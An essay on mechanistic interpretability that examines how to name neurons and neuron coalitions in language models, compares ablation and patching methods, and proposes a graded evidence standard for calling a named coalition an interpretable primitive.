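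Cammarata found the new name when he returned to the familiar grid of cat and car images and wondered for a few seconds what single thing the neuron might detect. Looking for a single description can uncover a real common feature, but someone who keeps looking will usually find one, and it may be too vague to exclude much. The flames and the pool table are good evidence only if he predicted the neuron's response to them before seeing it. According to Head Topics, whose article is an unsigned summary of other coverage, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common.

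Another of his examples is more convincing. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses. These strings were text in a standard encoding, and decoding them revealed more "pr" words. An analyst's imagination can't influence what the strings decode to, so this strongly supports giving the neuron a single name.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's main estimates. They come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and count the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range, which Cammarata calls poles. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata explains the offshoots as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one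 thing gradually extends to related things. In one neuron, "iy" led to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Counting poles instead of neurons makes whole neurons look easier to name than they are. If 90 percent of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ. The layer 19 neuron that responds negatively to English plurals and positively to Spanish and Portuguese verbs could count as two poles with one job each. The coalition method groups whole neurons, so it would have to put both jobs in the same coalition.

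Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Someone who knew only the name of the "iy" neuron would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", and someone told "iy and its offshoots" would not know which offshoots to expect. The essay counts such a neuron as having one job, but anyone predicting its responses would have to treat it as having at least two.

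Cammarata holds that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". The encoded web addresses show that this is sometimes true. As a general rule, though, it would make his thesis very hard to refute, because any neuron that looks mixed might just not have been described well enough yet.

The figures also depend on thresholds. A neuron with 70 percent of its strong activations on one theme and the rest on related themes has one main meaning if the cut-off is 50 percent, but several if it is 90 percent. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas his project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 percent in 2023. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The network has not changed since 2023, so the remaining explanations are better tools and a different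 standard. Mowshowitz also cautions against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a direct comparison, since those two figures come from different models as well.

Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Nobody has peer-reviewed the essay, and Goodfire has not yet published the technical companion paper it promised. A good test for that paper would be to write the names down, have other people use them to predict activations on new inputs, and report how often a name such as "V shape" gives better predictions than a list such as "cat faces or car fronts".

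Nanda also points out that even if every neuron had a clear name, the names might not reveal what several neurons do together. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. "Pointed socks" would be a bad name for the pair if the network used the combination for something else. The name of a coalition therefore has to be tested even when all its members have been named.

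### Concepts without a human word

Imposition assumes that the network lacks the named concept, but the network may also have concepts that the analyst lacks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines have different concepts, and that researchers should coin new words for the machines' concepts instead of describing them with existing ones. If they are right, a list of human concepts will sometimes lack the right name because nobody has coined it yet.

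A reader's comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks the estimated entropy of a physical system. The inputs that activate it would look like a strange mixture, and the researcher might call the direction polysemantic or settle for a rough name like "disorder". In this case the right word exists, and the researcher doesn't know enough to apply it. If a direction tracked a concept that no human has, its inputs would look like a strange mixture to everyone.

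Whether a concept is a direction is a separate question from whether people can understand it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes this point in a reply to a reader, adding that a network might mostly use linear features that are very hard to understand. A concept vector could then separate the examples perfectly, and the researcher could still have no idea what to call it.

Many cases probably lie in between. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No single English word means this, but a reader given a one-sentence explanation can guess which texts would activate the neuron, so lacking a word is a smaller obstacle than lacking the concept. But few people would think to put this concept on a list in advance, so a method that matches coalitions against a fixed list would label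 the neuron something like "bargains" or "satisfaction".

A coalition that matches nothing on the list may represent an unfamiliar concept or have no coherent function. One way to tell is to show people 50 inputs, marked by whether the coalition was active, and ask them to predict its response to 50 new ones. If they are right far more often than chance, the coalition follows a pattern that people can learn, even if they can't put it into words. If they are not, a machine-learning classifier trained on the same examples could still succeed, which would mean the pattern is regular but hard for people to grasp. The examples must include inputs that resemble the active ones but leave the coalition inactive. Otherwise people could succeed by recognising the general topic, which is how a coalition for doses of a medicine came to be called "health".

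## What removing or replacing a group of neurons shows

The matching tests for naming a coalition mostly measure when its neurons are active. To find out whether the model uses the coalition, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. Such an experiment can support four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't show whether the others are true.

| Claim | Experiment that bears on it | Result that counts against it |
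|---|---|---|
| The group matters | Remove the group, then remove other groups of the same size | The other groups have just as much effect |
| The model needs all of the group | Remove smaller parts of the group | A few of the neurons have the same effect as the whole |
| No other group would do | Look for groups with no members in common that have the same effect | Such a group exists |
| The group carries the named concept | Replace its activations with those from an input that differs only in the concept | The output stays the same |

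### The Lion King demonstration

Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons shows that removing a group of neurons can change a model's answer. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. Cammarata found a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons using an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly a model's parts influence one another and the answer on one prompt. After he removed them, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes this experiment and examines what it leaves open.

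Yavuz calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. It shows that the 18 neurons matter to this answer. The essay does not report why the group has 18 members, how Cammarata removed them or what smaller parts of the group do, so the experiment does not show whether the model needs all 18 or whether other neurons would work instead. Yavuz adds that the essay's wider claims about neurons do not depend on this example.

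The name "Lion King" doesn't explain the new answer well. Simba is in the same film, so the model could still identify the film without these neurons. They may have mainly helped with the last step of the riddle, from Simba to the character who killed his father.

A random control is also easier to beat than it looks, because the researcher chose the group for its effect and the control at random. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose separate effects on an answer's score vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 12 neurons that lower the score most would lower it by about 0.4 in total, while 12 random ones would typically change it by about 0.03. In a forum discussion of the post *do we need sparsity afterall*, its author reports flipping a model's decisions with as few as five neurons in late layers, and insists that the point is more than "sorting by gradient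 finds big effects". A researcher can support such a claim by choosing the neurons on some inputs and testing them on others.

### A group that matters without carrying the question's content

Yavuz, an engineer at a software company in Bursa, Turkey, published the paper in November 2026. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so the experiments use four smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured the effect of every subset for every question.

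In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The answer margin is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one. Yavuz estimated the effect of setting each neuron to zero by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the margin. He then zeroed each neuron in layers 14 and 21 to measure the real effect. The group for each question was the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.

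Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The separate effects added up almost exactly to the joint effect (R² = 0.99). When Yavuz reworded a question, the same subsets still had the largest effects. Zeroing groups chosen on these ten questions also lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new ones. Someone who had named the group "capital cities" could have cited the large effect, the random-neuron control and the transfer to new questions as support for the name.

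Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1 percent at most. The neurons are active at nearly the same level whatever the question. A typical activation is 2.53 in size and differs by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in activation, a shift of 0.12 would lower it by 27 × 0.12/2.53, or 1.3 percent, and shifts in different directions would partly cancel. The answer depends on a nearly constant signal, and there is no evidence in the results that this signal contains information about Paris.

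One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when the two options swapped places, so the signal might relate to the format of the questions. But the replacement activations all came from questions about capitals, so this control can rule out "Paris" as a name but not "a question about a capital". Ruling that out would take replacements from questions in the same format about other topics, such as rivers or currencies.

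### Zero, the average or another input

Zeroing and replacement gave opposite impressions of the same neurons because they make different changes.

| Ablation | New activation | What the effect measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model depends on the activation at all | A constant signal looks like content |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference inputs | Whether the activation's variation matters | The average may be a value the neuron never takes |
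| Resampling | The activation on another input | Whether the difference between the two inputs matters | The result depends on which input supplies it |
| Pre-fine-tuning | What the neuron would output with its old weights | Whether the change made by fine-tuning matters | Anything the original model already did is invisible |

If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 2, a value that later layers may never have received. Resampling always uses a value that a real input produced, but it can combine that value with activations from a different input elsewhere in the network.

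Zeroing can also understate a part's importance. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing with swapping across the 24 whole attention and MLP parts of GPT-2 small. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice was "Yahoo". When they replaced the first layer's MLP output at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" dropped to 95th. Zeroing and two other standard methods had ranked this MLP between 9th and 13th of the 24 parts, while their own comparison ranked it first.

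The comparison uses one index for each intervention,

$$ST=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the answer margin before the intervention and $Y'$ the margin after it. The denominator is the average squared difference between the margins of two unrelated prompts, so an index of 1 means that the intervention changes the margin as much as switching to a random prompt would. Guo and colleagues subtract the index for zeroing from the index for swapping. A positive difference suggests that the part carries content, since the wrong content does more harm than none. A negative difference suggests that the model only needs the part to be running. Yavuz's group for the capital questions clearly belongs to the second type.

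They also varied the donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement. When the donor differed in both its subject and the relation it asked about, swapping the first MLP gave an index of 0.214. The index was 0.172 if the donor had the same subject, but only 0.081 if it had the same relation. For the attention part of a late layer, sharing the subject had the larger effect, reducing the index from 0.067 to 0.014. They conclude that the early MLP carries information about the relation and the late attention carries information about the subject.

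A simpler name, such as "the prompt ends in *by*", may also fit the early MLP. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, and a first-layer MLP at the last token receives little other information. The design is still a good template for testing coalitions, because each donor holds one thing constant and so tests a specific name.

### How much of the group the model needs

Yavuz's second study uses two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", a model has to identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. Three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, could recall almost all the separate facts behind 20 such questions, but they answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge.

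For each chain that a model could answer, Yavuz ran the simple question for the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") and copied 12 neurons' activations at the last token into the run on the combined question. The answer counts as flipped if the bridge, which is the answer to the first step, becomes the model's preferred answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
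|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answers that began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median and range over chains | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest such subset for the Lion King chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped chains where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

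Flipping the answer rarely required patching all 12 neurons. In several chains, one was enough. The effect usually grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two separate parts of the group could each flip the answer.

Whether a group looks irreplaceable depends partly on how confident the model is. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five of them flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons are equally interchangeable in both cases. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets that each flipped the answer in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

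It is less clear what these groups represent. Patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by a median of 3.7, so it did push the model towards "Simba". The groups also lowered the margin by 152 to 189 percent on their own chains, but by only 9 to 18 percent on other chains. However, activations from a different chain's combined question still lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent. Roughly half of the effect therefore doesn't require the right bridge, although the estimate for Qwen is very uncertain (2 to 140 percent).

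Yavuz also selected neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing that group in Qwen3-1.7B changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" too, although zeroing added no information about Simba. Small models often give the bridge when they fail at the second step, so "Simba" is weak evidence about what the removed neurons contained. On a question about the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, the model with zeroed neurons answered "France", which is neither the correct answer nor the bridge.

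Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons clearly departed from additivity. On average, subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects. Synergistic coalitions could still be common, because Yavuz chose neurons that matter individually and would have missed those that matter only together.

The study is a small pilot by one author, with models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and at most 11 chains per model. It compared each group with a single random group and intervened only at the last token. Rounding errors of up to 0.5 in the scores could also hide small interactions. The finding that a random control and successful transfer are not enough still holds up well, because it needs only one clear counterexample. The proportions in the table could be very different in larger models.

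The average coalition has 28 neurons and therefore about 268 million subsets, too many to test one by one. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, recommends removing random combinations of neurons, fitting a model that adds up their separate effects, and checking its predictions on new combinations. If the predictions miss by more than measurement noise, the next step is to add pair effects to the model. A coalition of 28 would then need 28 separate effects and 378 pair effects, which a few thousand combinations could probably estimate. In a test on refusals by a 7-billion-parameter model, the additive model predicted the results of new interventions with an R² of 0.983, and adding pair effects brought no detectable improvement. Pair effects did help on a task where GPT-2 small has to choose between two names. If a coalition's effects only added up, the test would have failed to show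 the interaction that was supposed to justify grouping its neurons.

### Backups and explanations that are not unique

A group can look unimportant when it is removed because another group compensates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the same name task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help copy that name to the output. Removing all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28 from 2.57 (11 percent), because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

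Their method finds such backups by ablating each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. It ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

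These units are attention heads, but the problem carries over to coalitions. A main neuron and its backup are substitutes, and Chowdhury and colleagues' interaction score is negative for substitutes, so their method would tend to put the two in different coalitions. Ablating either coalition alone would then do little harm, and someone who ran only single ablations could conclude that neither matters. Repeating every ablation in a layer after removing one coalition would take another 500 or so tests for each coalition removed. The damage has to be measured at the model's final output, because later layers do the compensating and a score taken straight after the ablated layer doesn't include their effect.

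Two other papers question whether a model has a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Yavuz, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on toy tasks. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each of them sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour. In one very small circuit, no single connection was indispensable.

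An explanation can be true without being the only true one, and this affects how a coalition should be named. "A coalition that carries query-term coverage" may be justified where "the query-term coverage coalition" is not, because "the" implies that no other coalition carries it.

Having several routes to a fact doesn't make each route hard to understand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. A researcher who ablated this neuron only on questions about hacking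 tools could easily mislabel it as a neuron for passwords.

### Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning

Chowdhury and colleagues ablate a coalition by restoring its weights from before fine-tuning. This helps to explain how a general model became a search model, and it avoids artificially setting the neurons to zero. However, training never produced this combination of old neurons and fine-tuned later layers.

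The ablation tests only the change that fine-tuning made to a neuron, but the statistic used to name the coalition is computed from the whole activation, so the name may describe something the ablation doesn't test. Suppose a coalition's average activation was $2c$ before fine-tuning and is $2c + 0.3\ell$ afterwards, where $c$ is query-term coverage and $\ell$ is passage length, both with a variance of 1 and independent of each other. The $R^2$ with coverage is then 4/4.09, or 0.98, so the coalition is named "query-term coverage". Restoring the old weights removes only $0.3\ell$. Any loss of performance therefore comes from losing the information about length, and the ablation provides no causal evidence for the name.

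One could close this gap by matching concepts to the change itself, the activation after fine-tuning minus the activation with the old weights. That would also reveal a change that is the same for every input. Such a shift could strongly affect the output without carrying any content, like the constant signal in Yavuz's capital questions.

### Changing only the concept

To test whether a coalition carries "query-term coverage", a researcher needs two inputs that differ in coverage and as little else as possible. For the query "cheap flights Lisbon", one passage could include "cheap flights to Lisbon this spring" and the other "low-cost air fares to Lisbon this spring". They mean nearly the same thing, but the first contains all three query words and the second contains only "Lisbon".

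Suppose the model scores the first passage 0.80 and the second 0.65. The researcher runs the model on the second passage, overwrites only the coalition's activations with those from the first, and gets 0.74. The coalition has restored

$$\frac{0.74-0.65}{0.80-0.65}=0.6$$

of the difference. Patching in the opposite direction, from the second passage into the first, should lower the score. The two passages have different numbers of tokens, so the simplest place to patch is the last token, at the cost of missing whatever the coalition does earlier in the text. Patching the whole layer gives a ceiling. If it restores 0.7 of the difference, a coalition that restores 0.6 carries most of what the layer has to offer.

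Other pairs of passages test whether the name is too broad or wrong. A passage about "cheap flights to Lisbon this autumn" has the same coverage as the first one, so swapping the coalition's activations between them should change very little. "Lisbon bans cheap flights" also contains every query word but is useless to someone who wants to book. If the coalition carries only coverage, swapping its activations between this passage and the first should barely change the scores. If the swap instead moves the low score towards the high one, the coalition carries something closer to relevance.

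These experiments need many queries and two kinds of controls, random groups of the same size and groups that affect the score as strongly as the coalition does. A small effect is ambiguous, because other coalitions may carry the same information and outweigh the patched one. Patching several coalitions together would show whether that is the reason.

The replacement activations can also come from the name itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on single neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ablated a neuron, had its activations simulated from a written description alone, and measured how much of the damage the simulated values repaired. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage they estimate could be repaired. Goodfire was reporting on its own method,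 and nobody has yet tried this with a coalition. The simulation would then have to produce values for about 28 neurons from one short name. Repeating it with a plausible but wrong name, such as "passage length", would show how much of the repair any reasonable set of values could achieve.

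## The evidence needed to call a named coalition an interpretable primitive

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that concept vectors could turn coalitions into "interpretable primitives", but they do not define the phrase. It implies that people can understand the group of neurons, that explanations need not break it down further, and that it recurs across inputs or tasks. A group can meet one of these requirements but not another.

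### Understandable, whole and recurring

A group of neurons is interpretable if someone who knows its name can predict its behaviour. "Primitive" is harder to define, because any group can be split into neurons, but a workable criterion is that naming the parts separately would not improve the predictions.

Suppose a coalition changes a ranking model's score by

$$0.3 \times (\text{query words found in the passage}) - 0.1 \times (\text{words in the query})$$

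On three-word queries, the coalition adds 0.9 times the share of query words found, minus 0.3. A researcher who tested only three-word queries would name it "share of query words found". On a six-word query with three words found, the share is a half, so the researcher would expect the coalition to add 0.15, but it adds 0.30. The name is easy to understand and fits every input tested, but explaining the coalition's behavior on longer queries requires splitting it into neurons that count matches and neurons that respond to query length.

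Each of the other requirements can also fail on its own. A group that tracks an unfamiliar quantity may work as a unit on every task while nobody can predict what activates it. A group that represents word overlap in web search may respond to something else in legal documents, so its name is clear and its members belong together, but only for web search.

Sparse autoencoder features can have a clear meaning without being atomic, which researchers had hoped they would be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another. They found that features from larger autoencoders were often combinations of features from a smaller one.

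Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They judge whether features are atomic by how efficiently the whole vocabulary describes things. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. Under their assumptions, any smaller vocabulary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many words for one situation. They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features found at a size of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones.

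The two results are compatible, since many features can persist while others decompose. Peng and colleagues also assume an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, and the prediction that features persist could hold for other reasons. So no general result about features can settle whether a particular coalition needs to be decomposed.

### A graded standard

No published framework defines when a named coalition counts as a primitive. The standard in the table combines requirements from separate papers with checks that the coalition results show are needed, and nobody has applied it yet. Each row assumes that the coalition has passed the rows above it.

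| Evidence | What a researcher has to show | Error it rules out | What the researcher may then write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Other seeds and data samples give a group with mostly the same members | The search produced the group by accident | "A reproducible group" |
| Prediction | A name fixed in advance predicts the group's activity on new inputs | The researcher fitted the name to inputs already seen | "Responds to X on inputs like these" |
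| Rivals | The name beats other plausible names, and the group beats others of its size | Many names or groups would have done as well | "Responds to X more than to similar concepts" |
| Intervention | Changing only X changes the group, and patching the group changes the output as expected | The group merely correlates with X, or the model ignores it | "Carries X" |
| Boundaries | No smaller group and no different group does as well | The name belongs to a few members, or to several groups | "The unit that carries X" |
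| Transfer | The group keeps its name on another task | The name describes one dataset | "An interpretable primitive" |

**Recurrence** can fail because the algorithm samples different candidate groups, different passages supply the activations, or fine-tuning goes differently. Models fine-tuned from the same base are easy to compare, because neuron 512 in a given layer starts with the same weights in each. Neurons in networks trained from scratch don't correspond in this way, so a researcher would have to match them by behaviour.

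Two unrelated partitions overlap little by chance. If each divides 14,000 neurons into 500 equal groups, a 28-neuron group in one will contain, on average, less than one pair that is also grouped together in the other. A coalition that keeps 20 of its 28 members across runs has therefore clearly recurred.

Membership may be too strict a test if neurons can substitute for one another. Autoencoders have a similar problem, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur between runs carry most of the useful signal. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but together they span a space that does recur. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched features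 have the same effect on the output, as well as how many point in similar directions. The paper leaves open whether a matched feature keeps its name. A researcher could test this for coalitions by naming each run's groups separately and comparing the names of overlapping groups.

**Prediction** requires the researcher to write down the name, the measure and the passing score before looking at the test inputs. Yavuz did something similar in the study of neuron groups, recording definitions and decision rules before each step and listing every later change in an appendix.

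A name's score also depends on which inputs the measure includes. Scoring only the most active inputs rewards names that are too broad, as in the earlier example of the coalition named "health". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that scoring only the inputs that fit the name rewards names that are too narrow. Its example is a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. Every picture of a dog activates the neuron, so this measure doesn't distinguish "dog" from "pet".

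Each mistake has its own test. One randomly deletes half the labels of the correct concept, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. Only five of 18 measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation also did best at identifying the right name for neurons whose function was already known. But it failed when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most and the other half were random, a common way of saving money on labels. Coalition researchers should therefore sample test passages without favouring those that activate the group most.

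A test of the proposed name has to include concepts that usually occur with it, since outperforming an unrelated concept is weak evidence for the name. The test should also compare the group with the best single neuron and a weighted combination of neurons, not only with random groups.

**Intervention** should test both whether the group responds to word overlap and whether it affects the output. The rest of the model can ignore a group that responds to word overlap, and a group with a constant signal can affect the output without carrying information about word overlap. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that successful patching identifies a sufficient way to control the output, not a necessary or unique one. The paper recommends patching in both directions, once to try to restore the behaviour and once to try to remove it.

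A coalition's **boundaries** raise two problems with different remedies. If four of 28 neurons do as well as all 28, the researcher should give the name to those four. If a separate group does equally well, the original group may still deserve its name, but an explanation that mentions only one group is incomplete.

**Transfer** is last because a name that holds on one task is already useful there. But a primitive is meant to be reusable, so that people don't have to work out its meaning again for every explanation.

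### Published criteria for explanations

The closest published standard is the framework in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its five dimensions are attribution faithfulness (how well a method's importance scores agree with the effects of real interventions), completeness (the share of a behaviour that the explanation accounts for), stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

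Most parts of the graded standard have a counterpart in the literature, but two published requirements have none.

| Published requirement | Nearest evidence in the graded standard |
|---|---|
| The same findings across seeds, settings and paraphrases (Barez and colleagues) | Recurrence |
| People predict the model better with the explanation than without it (Barez and colleagues) | Prediction |
| Separate test data, and a measure that penalises names that are too broad or too narrow (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Prediction and rivals |
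| Necessity, sufficiency and specificity (Barez and colleagues) | Intervention and boundaries |
| A content-matched control, the sizes of sufficient subsets, and the model's original margin (Yavuz) | Intervention and boundaries |
| Completeness (Barez and colleagues) | None |
| A statement of the assumptions behind a causal claim (*Position* (2026)) | None |

The required evidence does not include completeness because completeness applies to an explanation of a whole behaviour, and one coalition is only a part. It leaves out the sufficiency score of Barez and colleagues for the same reason. That score measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the group is set to reference values. No group of 28 neurons could rank passages alone, so a low score would not be evidence against the group's name.

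Their specificity score is more useful. It divides the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a group changes the score by 0.12 on tests of word overlap and by 0.02 and 0.01 on two controls, its specificity is 0.12/0.15 = 0.8. The specificity score depends heavily on the choice of controls. Adding ten more controls with an effect of 0.02 each would reduce it to 0.34, so researchers should also report the separate effects.

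Barez and colleagues mainly evaluate methods, and they expect a strong method to do well on all five dimensions. The graded standard instead applies to one named group at a time, because a method can have good averages while many of its individual names are wrong. It also orders the evidence, so a group that passes only the earlier tests still supports a limited claim. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that testing everything takes a lot of resources, and both problems apply equally to the graded standard.

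Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, question whether one name is enough to describe a neuron. Their method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. They found that a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to several quite different concepts. Like the image clustering of O'Mahony and colleagues, their method could be used to check whether one name covers everything a coalition responds to.

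Kopf and colleagues' scores need careful interpretation, though. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged an AUROC of 0.85, while the average over all five was 0.65. Rival methods had only one description per neuron, so comparing them with the higher figure favours the new method. The measure also compares texts written to fit a description with random texts, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that such comparisons favour names that are too narrow. Kopf and colleagues' control of assigning descriptions at random is worth copying, and it lowered the scores to about chance.

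### A coalition named "share of query words found in the document"

Suppose a researcher studies a model trained to rank passages by relevance and finds a coalition of 24 neurons whose average activation rises with the covered query term ratio. The researcher proposes the name "share of query words found in the document". A relevance model is a better place to test this name because it did not learn to output the ratio.

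The main difficulty is that the share of query words found in a passage usually rises together with other statistics. Purpose-written passages can separate them. For the query "cheap flights Lisbon", one 50-word passage contains each query word once, and another contains "Lisbon" three times and neither of the other words. Both have a normalised frequency of 3/50 = 0.06, but the share of query words found is 1 in the first and 1/3 in the second.

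Rare words usually count for more in search, and "Lisbon" is rarer than "cheap". The researcher can cancel this difference by writing two more passages, one that repeats "cheap" and one that repeats "flights". Averaged over the three, the total rarity of the matched words is the same as in the first passage. Other comparisons separate the name from its remaining rivals:

| Comparison | Share found | What stays fixed | Rival it tests |
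|---|---|---|---|
| Each query word once, or one query word three times | 1 → 1/3 | Passage length and total frequency | Word frequency |
| Each query word once, or each twice | 1 → 1 | Passage length | Word frequency and BM25 |
| 50 words with three matches, or 100 words with six | 1 → 1 | Normalised frequency | Passage length |
| A three-word query, or the same query with three more words that the passage lacks | 1 → 1/2 | The passage and the number of words found | Number of words found |
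| A passage that answers the query, or one that uses the same words without answering it | 1 → 1 | Length and frequency | Relevance |

If the name is right, the coalition's activity should fall in the first and fourth comparisons and barely change in the others. Passages with repeated words can read strangely, so the researcher should also check that real pairs that already match on length and frequency give the same results. Choosing the name using 100 queries and testing it on another 100 avoids counting several passages for one query as independent evidence.

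The patching experiments follow the earlier design for query-term coverage, but patch between the passage with all three words and the one with a single word. The control donor is a passage with the same share of query words, so patching from it should change nothing. The results in the next table are **invented** and only illustrate what passing or failing would look like.

| Evidence | Invented result that passes | Invented result that fails |
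|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | In five fine-tuning runs, at least 18 of the 24 neurons stay together | The closest group in another run shares three neurons |
| Prediction | On new queries, the group's average follows the share with an R² of 0.60, and people who know the name predict the more active passage 85% of the time, against 55% without it | R² is 0.60 on the queries used for naming and 0.10 on new ones |
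| Rivals | The best rival name, BM25, reaches 0.30, and none of 10,000 random groups exceeds 0.20 | BM25 reaches 0.59 |
| Intervention | Only the two comparisons that change the share affect the group, and patching restores half the score gap while the control donor has almost no effect | Patching restores half the gap, but the control donor changes the score just as much |
| Boundaries | The best 12 members restore a quarter of the gap, and the best other coalition restores a twelfth | Four members restore almost half the gap |
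| Transfer | In a model fine-tuned from the same base to spot duplicate questions, the group follows the share of shared words with an R² of 0.55 | R² is 0.05 on duplicate questions |

The next step depends on which test fails. If BM25 does as well as the proposed name, the researcher can call the coalition "word overlap" until better-matched passages separate the two. If the name fails on duplicate questions, the researcher should limit it to search. If the control donor has a large effect, the researcher has to drop the name, because the coalition must be carrying some other difference between passages.

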